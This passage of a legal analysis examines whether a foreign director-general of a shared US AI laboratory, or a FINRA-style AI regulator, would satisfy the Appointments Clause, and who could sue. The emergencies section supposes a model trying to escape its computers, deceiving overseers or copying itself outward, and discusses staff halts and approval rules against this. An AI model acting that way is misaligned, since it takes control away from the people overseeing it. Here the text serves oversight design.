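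The fourth design keeps her authority but adds a US appointment. The President nominates her from candidates that the member states suggest, and the Senate confirms her. The Panama Canal Commission had a foreign Administrator on roughly these terms, so her nationality should not matter, but the terms of the agreement might. If the President may refuse a candidate, ask for others and dismiss her, the appointment is probably valid. If the member states send one name and the President must accept it, the member states are choosing the director instead of the President.

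Her appointment would also not cover the members of the council above her. The President appointed the Panama Canal Commission's whole board as well as its Administrator. If the AI project's council could give her binding instructions, she would be carrying out decisions by people with no US appointment. The statute would have to make the council advisory, or the President would have to appoint its members too.

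The last design leaves an American in charge and gives the council only the power to block a training run or a release. A reasonable argument for it is that the council could not start anything, hire anyone or spend money, and that the Ninth Circuit let state appointees hold a similar power over federal electricity purchases. But the Supreme Court treated the airport review board's veto as federal power, and the Justice Department doubted that state appointees could overrule a federal official. Veto power can also give the council control of the project, because the project's main business is deciding which models to build.

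A court would probably strike down a veto that a statute makes binding on a federal laboratory, but this is the least certain of the five results. Neither domestic case involved foreign governments, and the Supreme Court did not decide the Appointments Clause question in the airport case.

The members could get some of the same protection without a legal veto. Belfield describes chips that start a large training run only after several parties have approved it with cryptographic signatures, which he likens to sharing out a veto. If the partners supplied those chips, they would be setting conditions on the use of their own equipment. If the Energy Department owned the chips, a court would look for the law that stopped federal staff from removing the approval requirement, and would face much the same question as it would with a veto written into a statute.

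| Design | Nearest precedent | Likely result | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orders bind federal staff directly | Foreign command of US troops | Unlawful without an Article II appointment | High |
| Orders stand unless a US officer reverses them | SEC judges in *Lucia* | Unlawful if the member states make the appointment | Fairly high |
| Orders have no force until a US officer adopts them | *Andrade* and WTO rulings | Lawful for major decisions, doubtful for daily orders | High for major decisions, moderate for daily ones |
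| Director also holds an Article II appointment | Panama Canal Commission | Lawful if the President can refuse candidates and dismiss the director | High, but moderate if only the members may propose candidates |
| Council holds only a veto | Northwest power council and airport review board | Probably unlawful if a statute makes the veto binding | Low |

### A private regulator under federal supervision

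The difference between review and adoption also arises in a debate over regulating private AI companies. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. He wanted the body working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Companies would at first share their models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*).

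In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Zac Morgan (2026) argues that such a regulator would be unconstitutional because FINRA itself is. He points out that FINRA examines brokers, enforces federal securities law and writes regulations without properly appointed officers, and concludes that "the presidency can't be privatized". Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for free markets and doubts that AI needs this kind of regulator.

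The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) made the argument in more detail in a brief filed two weeks earlier in the D.C. Circuit. Nearly all securities traders must join a body like FINRA, and FINRA can end a broker's career. The foundation quotes Judge Justin Walker, who called FINRA's hearing officers "near carbon copies" of the SEC judges in *Lucia*. It also warns that Congress could avoid *Slaughter* by replacing the Federal Trade Commission with a nonprofit "Federal Trade Corporation" whose leaders the President could not choose or dismiss. Ryan (2026) also raises appointments objections to FINRA and to the bodies that oversee auditors and horse racing.

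Judge Beryl Howell had already rejected the appointments argument in April 2026, in a suit by two brokerage firms. She wrote that "no FINRA employee or board member is an officer of the United States", according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. She reasoned that FINRA grew out of a private association founded in 1939 and that the SEC can change FINRA's rules and its decisions in particular cases. The firms planned to appeal.

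Another judge on the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had taken a similar view in *Kim v. FINRA* (2023). She thought an appointments claim required proof that the government permanently controls FINRA, and the plaintiff had conceded that it does not. PIABA (2023), an association of lawyers who represent investors, argued in a brief that FINRA's hearing officers and board members lack significant independent power. It added that applying the Clause would stop FINRA from enforcing its rules until Congress amended the law.

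The SEC's supervision is not enough for this defence, because the SEC also supervised the judges in *Lucia*. The defence depends equally on FINRA being outside the government. An AI regulator that Congress designed, with compulsory membership, would have a weaker claim to be private than an association that brokers formed themselves. It might still pass the test in *Lebron* if the companies, rather than the government, chose most of its board.

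Thomas, who favours a FINRA for AI, has proposed a design that partly meets the objection. A federal agency would have to approve each rule before it took effect, so the agency would be adopting the rules. But the regulator's own staff would examine companies, and its adjudicators would decide contested cases. Their decisions could be appealed to the board, then to the agency and finally to a court, though that review would still leave the adjudicators open to the comparison with the SEC's judges. The foundation's argument is therefore stronger against the enforcement system than against the rules.

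Two other features could cause trouble. Thomas suggests that Congress might name the first independent board members in the statute. If those members were officers, this would repeat the mistake in *Buckley*, where Congress had given its own leaders appointments to make. He also sees it as an advantage that only the board could remove its members, because the President could not then interfere, but the foundation considers that independence itself a constitutional violation.

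Howell's ruling would do little to help an international director of a federal laboratory. She found that FINRA had no officers because it was not part of the government, and the Energy Department plainly is. The ruling would help an international organisation that owned its own laboratory, though the comparison is imperfect because governments would have created the organisation. Thomas would not extend the FINRA model to foreign participants. Foreign AI companies would have to follow the rules in the United States but would have no vote on them, partly because their staff could not get clearance to see the most sensitive tests.

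### When a decision cannot wait for a signature

In 2024, before Howell's ruling, the D.C. Circuit ruled more narrowly in the same brokerage dispute, in a way that may be useful for AI. It let FINRA continue its case against Alpine Securities but barred it from expelling the firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Expulsion would force the firm to close its securities-trading business, and a later victory at the SEC could not undo that, as the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog Notice & Comment explains. Judge Walker would have stopped the whole proceeding, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024), but the majority did not decide whether FINRA's staff needed appointments.

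The ruling rested on the limits of delegation to private bodies, so it does not show that review satisfies the Appointments Clause. It does suggest that advance approval is most needed for AI decisions that cannot be reversed, such as publishing a model's weights. A laboratory that stops a training run by mistake can usually start it again, losing some time and money.

The decisions that are hardest to reverse rarely have to be made in minutes. Hastings-Woodhouse would have her board vote before training begins, after the main stage of training, before anyone uses the model inside the project, and whenever staff want to give it new permissions. Because these steps are all planned, a Secretary could read the test results at each one, hear from scientists who disagree, and refuse to sign.

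Emergencies are harder. During training, a model might try to escape from its computers or deceive its overseers. Hastings-Woodhouse also mentions the possibility, which she calls speculative, that an AI could improve itself far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes. She would therefore let any member of the technical staff halt a run immediately. They might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour, and longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board.

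An international director could probably share in this power without much legal risk. A halt would take effect before a US officer approved it, which counts against the arrangement under OLC's 2007 definition. But a position is unlikely to count as an office if every junior engineer also has its main power. The case would be stronger still if each halt expired after an hour unless a US official extended it, because the director alone could not then keep the laboratory closed.

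The Secretary could also decide in advance how staff should respond to some emergencies, for example by ordering them to stop any run in which a model copies itself to an outside computer. If the director reported that this had happened, staff who stopped the run would be following the Secretary's own rule. Such an order differs from those in which Reagan and Clinton accepted future trade rulings, because the Secretary would know exactly what she had approved. A rule that told staff to stop whenever the director thought it wise would have the same flaw as the trade orders.

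Where neither method fits, an American duty officer would have to decide quickly. Speed alone should not make the approval a sham. Doctors and military commanders often make real decisions in minutes, but they have training, information and the authority to say no. A duty officer who saw only the director's summary would be in a much weaker position. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer for brokers in other challenges to FINRA, made a similar complaint to Financial Planning, calling the SEC's review "symbolic at best" because it relies on a record that FINRA compiled. The duty officer would need direct access to the monitoring data and to advisers who did not report to the director.

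Rozenshtein (2025) warns in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that some military and cyber systems already act in milliseconds, too fast for meaningful oversight. A future laboratory might give much of its research to AI agents that make thousands of choices an hour. If the director instructed the agents directly, no American official could approve every instruction, and there might be few federal employees left to receive them.

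In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) argues that when AI acts this fast, approval beforehand matters at least as much as review afterwards. He wants Congress to approve the government's riskiest AI systems before agencies use them, in a process loosely like the Senate's confirmation of officials. In a shared laboratory, a US officer could do the same on a smaller scale by approving the AI agents' goals, computing budget and permissions before the agents start work. The director could then manage the agents within those limits, but would need the officer's approval to widen them.

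## Who could sue, and what a court could order

Believing a law is unconstitutional is not enough to sue over it in federal court. The trade panels have operated since 1989 without a court ruling on the Appointments Clause, partly because so few people could sue. But an appointments objection can change a project without a lawsuit if the government's lawyers accept it.

### Advice inside the government

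Before the President signed an agreement creating the example project, officials would probably ask OLC whether the director-general needed a US appointment. OLC's opinions do not bind Congress or the courts, but the Congressional Research Service notes that OLC regards its formal opinions as binding on the executive branch. If OLC concluded that a US appointment was needed, the negotiators would have to change the director-general's powers or the method of appointment, even though no judge had considered the question.

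A favourable OLC opinion would offer less security, because OLC has changed its definition of an officer before. A later administration could change it again and tell federal scientists to stop following the director's orders.

Court decisions about other agencies can have the same effect. *Lucia* concerned only the SEC's judges, but the Justice Department reportedly advised department heads across the government to ratify the appointments of their own administrative law judges, and many did. A ruling against another international body could lead the government to restructure the laboratory before anyone sued over it.

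### Standing when American staff carry out the orders

To have standing, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury, a link between the injury and the defendant's conduct, and a good chance that a court order would help. When judges decide standing, they assume the plaintiff is right about the law.

In *New Mexico v. Musk* (2025), the government argued that agency officials, not Musk, had caused the states' losses. Judge Chutkan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this argument at the first stage of the case. The states alleged that officials who resisted DOGE lost their posts, and she reasoned that "acts obtained through threats are not independent", so it did not matter who had "technically pushed the button".

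The link between the director-general and the injury would be even easier to show if a statute required federal scientists to obey the director-general. But if the Secretary of Energy considered each proposal and could refuse it, the Secretary's own decision would cause the injury, and a plaintiff would have little to challenge under the Clause.

### A scientist who refuses an order

A federal scientist whom the director-general demotes for refusing to start a training run has clearly suffered an injury, but one who only fears demotion may be suing too early. In *Sharon Andrade et al., Appellants, v. Charles A. Lauer* (Wright, 1984), an earlier round of the litigation that produced *Andrade v. Regnery*, 28 employees of a small Justice Department office claimed that the officials behind job cuts had no valid appointments. The D.C. Circuit let the seven who had lost their jobs or been demoted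 pursue that claim without first using their union's grievance procedure. It found the claim premature for the other 21, who only feared later cuts, because nobody could yet know who would order those cuts or whether that person would hold a valid appointment.

A scientist who merely objected to working under a foreign director would probably also have to wait to sue until the laboratory disciplined her or firmly decided to.

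She might also have to start outside district court. In *Elgin v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a dismissed federal employee had to take even a constitutional claim to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil service disputes, and then to the Federal Circuit. The Court restated the general rule in May 2026 in a case about immigration judges' public speeches, published with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026). The Fourth Circuit had questioned whether the rule should still apply after the President removed two of the Board's members. The Supreme Court reversed because neither side had raised that question.

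The law is not entirely settled, because Judge Chuang has let USAID workers pursue their Appointments Clause claim in district court. If *Elgin* applies, the scientist could still get a ruling on the Clause, but only after the Board has dealt with her case.

### Companies, and what *Axon* allows

A company that the council barred from releasing its own model would almost certainly have standing. Its lost sales would be an injury, and when the government acts directly against a plaintiff, courts usually find it easy to conclude that the government caused the injury and that a ruling could remedy it.

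A company that wanted time on the laboratory's computers would find it slightly harder to sue. It should be able to show that it had applied, or was about to, and would probably have succeeded without the director's interference. In March 2026, at an early stage of the case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted a similar claim from scientists who said DOGE was blocking grant applications that agencies would otherwise probably have approved.

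Suppose Congress let the council's hearing officers decide whether a private company's model was too dangerous to release, with an appeal to the council and then to a federal appeals court. The company would normally have to finish that process before a judge considered its constitutional objection. Under *Axon v. FTC* (2023), it might be able to raise that objection in a district court before the hearing began.

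The Federal Trade Commission accused Axon Enterprise, which makes policing equipment, of unfair competition for buying its closest competitor. Michelle Cochran, an accountant, faced a second SEC hearing because her first was invalid under *Lucia*. Both argued that the administrative law judges had too much protection from dismissal to hear their cases. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that they could sue immediately, but the Court did not decide whether their argument was right.

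Justice Kagan asked whether waiting would rule out meaningful review, whether the claim was separate from the matters the agency normally decides, and whether it lay outside the agency's expertise. The first answer depended on the kind of injury, and Axon and Cochran objected to facing an illegitimate decision-maker at all. Kagan wrote that a "proceeding that has already happened cannot be undone," so an appeals court could later cancel the agency's order but could not repair that injury.

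In *Axon*, Justice Kagan stressed that the cost and disruption of a hearing do not justify skipping it. She distinguished *Elgin* because a court can repair a wrongful dismissal by reinstating the employee with back pay. *Axon* therefore helps a company facing a hearing much more than a scientist facing discipline. Although the case concerned officials' protection from removal, an objection to how the council's officers were appointed seems to challenge their power to proceed just as directly.

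### Contractors, states and members of Congress

A contractor whose work the director-general cancels can easily show that it lost money, but federal contract claims worth more than $10,000 generally belong in the Court of Federal Claims. In her March 2026 opinion, Chutkan held that she could not review grants that agencies had already ended, but that she could strike down an unlawful policy about ending grants in future. By the same reasoning, a contractor could ask a district court to set aside the director-general's rules for cancelling contracts if those rules were likely to affect it again. It would have to seek money for the lost contract in the Court of Federal Claims.

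States can also sue over lost federal money. Washington State University had expected about $9.5 million from USAID, and New Mexico's mining agency could not draw on funds it used to make abandoned mines safe. Chutkan thought these losses were enough for standing. She also accepted New Mexico's complaint that DOGE had gained access to its bank details and other private data, though the state did not allege that DOGE had published them. Because the states later withdrew, no appeals court ruled on her view of their standing.

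A state would have similar grounds to sue the laboratory if its university lost promised computing time or the director obtained its confidential data. The state would struggle if it argued only that criminals might one day use a released model to attack its power grid. That injury would depend on the choices of people outside the case, so a court would probably call it speculative.

Members of Congress have the weakest claim. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that six members could not sue over a new presidential power to cancel items of spending, which they said had reduced the value of their votes. The next year it let New York City and others who stood to lose money challenge the same power, and it struck the power down. A senator who never got to vote on the director-general could expect the same result as the six members. The Senate as a body might have a stronger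 claim if the President created the post without Congress, but it would have little basis to complain of being bypassed if it had passed the statute that let other governments choose the director-general.

### Foreign affairs and secrecy

Judicial deference in foreign affairs would not stop these plaintiffs from suing, but it could make a judge more willing to uphold the project. Defenders of the trade panels expected deference to have that effect.

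The political question doctrine could end a case earlier, as it did for the soldier Michael New in the military courts, but it should be a smaller obstacle to a suit about the director's appointment. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), a family wanted "Israel" recorded as the birthplace on the passport of a child born in Jerusalem, as a statute allowed. Lower courts thought the dispute too political to decide, but the Supreme Court disagreed because judges had only to decide whether the statute was constitutional, which is ordinary judicial work. Courts can probably also decide whether the person running the laboratory needs a US appointment, even though whether the United States should share its AI research is a political question.

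Secrecy could also make it harder to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists lacked standing to challenge a surveillance programme because they could not show that it would intercept their communications. A company might similarly suspect that the council had blocked its access to the laboratory but be unable to prove it. The government can also withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, a privilege the Supreme Court recognised in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953).

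This would matter less if an unclassified statute and agreement set out the director's powers, since the plaintiff could rely on those texts, but a great deal if the government said that a US officer had approved every order and the approvals were classified.

The laboratory could also punish a scientist by withdrawing her security clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board may not review the merits of such a decision. She might still argue that the person who made the decision had no valid appointment, but *Egan* would make her case harder.

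### What a court could order

When an improperly appointed judge rules against someone, the usual remedy is a new hearing. In *Ryder v. United States* (1995), two of the three Coast Guard court judges who reviewed Ryder's conviction lacked valid appointments. A higher military court let the conviction stand anyway, but the Supreme Court ordered a new hearing before a properly appointed panel because Ryder had raised his objection in time.

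*Lucia* added that the same judge could not conduct the new hearing, even if he had since received a valid appointment. If the council's hearing officer had barred a company's model, the company could therefore expect somebody else to decide the matter again. The justices left room for an exception where no substitute exists, and that exception might apply if the whole council had made the decision.

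A court can also remove the part of a statute that causes the violation. In *Arthrex*, the Supreme Court removed the bar on review and sent the case back to the acting head of the patent office to decide whether to rehear it. The company did not get a new hearing before different patent judges, because the violation came from the lack of review, not from how the judges were appointed.

The *Arthrex* remedy of adding review worked because a department head had appointed the patent judges. It would not be enough for the example project, whose director is elected by the member states. A court would have to strike out either the election, which would leave the laboratory without a director, or the duty of federal staff to obey the director, which would make the director an adviser. The second option would do less damage to the project.

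In *Buckley*, the Supreme Court was more lenient, treating the Federal Election Commission's earlier decisions as valid and delaying its judgment for thirty days so that Congress could reconstitute the Commission. The justices later explained that this approach prevents the chaos of endless suits over every past act. But in *Ryder* they refused to extend it to a man who wanted his own case reheard, noting that the *Buckley* plaintiffs had asked only for a declaration and an order against the Commission. Thirty days would also be very short for a project whose other members might have to agree to any change.

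The remedies would affect completed work differently:

| Remedy | A finished model still inside the laboratory | Model weights already shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New decision (*Ryder*, *Lucia*) | A US officer decides afresh whether to keep, use or delete it | The officer can stop further sharing but cannot recall the copies |
| Part of the statute removed (*Arthrex*) | The Secretary may reconsider the model or leave it in use | The change helps only with later releases |
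| Past acts left valid (*Buckley*) | The laboratory keeps the model while Congress repairs the law | The release stands, and later ones need a lawful decision |

A US officer might ratify the international official's earlier decision. After *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), a case about the president's power to dismiss the head of a consumer protection agency, an appeals court let the agency's head ratify an earlier demand for information. Ratifying a finished training run could be a real choice, because the officer could still order the laboratory to delete the model. Ratification would mean little if the weights had already been published, because the officer could no longer undo their release.

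An order before the release would help a plaintiff far more than one after it. To get one quickly, the plaintiff must show that serious and irreparable harm is imminent. Judge Chutkan refused the states a temporary order in February 2025 because they had not shown this clearly enough. The harm from publishing weights should be easier to show, but a plaintiff might not learn the release date in time to seek an order.

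Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), an injunction may be no broader than necessary to give each plaintiff complete relief. That limit matters little here, because a court cannot block publication of the model's weights for one person and allow it for everyone else. The harder problem is finding a plaintiff. A company whose trade secrets the weights might reveal would have a good claim to standing, but a member of the public who feared misuse of the model probably would not.

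### What Congress could write into the statute

The Congressional Research Service lists leaving the statute alone and waiting to see what the courts do as one option for a doubtful appointment. That would be a poor choice for an AI project, because the first ruling might come after the laboratory had released a model.

An adoption rule would protect the project best. The statute could provide that no decision of the council or the director-general has legal effect on federal staff, federal property or private companies until a named US officer approves it. It should also require the officer to record the reasons and evidence for major decisions. If someone sued, the government could then prove who made the decision, which it has struggled to do in the DOGE litigation.

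Congress could add a fallback for any powers the director can exercise without approval. If a court held that the director could not exercise those powers, the director's orders would become recommendations to the Secretary, and the American deputy would run the laboratory in the meantime. The Secretary should have to consider each recommendation separately. The statute could also give her a fixed period to review the director's earlier decisions and ratify those she agreed with.

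To get cases to court quickly, Congress could let challengers go directly to the D.C. Circuit, as the trade statute does, but without that statute's rule that only people who took part in a panel case may sue. Anyone with constitutional standing should be able to bring a challenge. Congress could also require thirty days' notice before a release and create a procedure for judges to examine secret evidence. If the project is classified, the notice would go confidentially to affected companies. The drawback is that a competitor could use the same procedure to delay a harmless model.

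Finally, a severability clause should specify which provision a court should strike first. Under an ordinary clause, courts save whatever they can, so a judge would have to guess whether Congress cared more about the election of the director or the duty to obey. Congress could specify that courts should strike the duty to obey and keep the funding, the staff and the council's advisory role. The founding agreement would need a matching term. Otherwise, a court order that brought the laboratory into line with the Constitution could also put the United States in breach of its promise to the other members.
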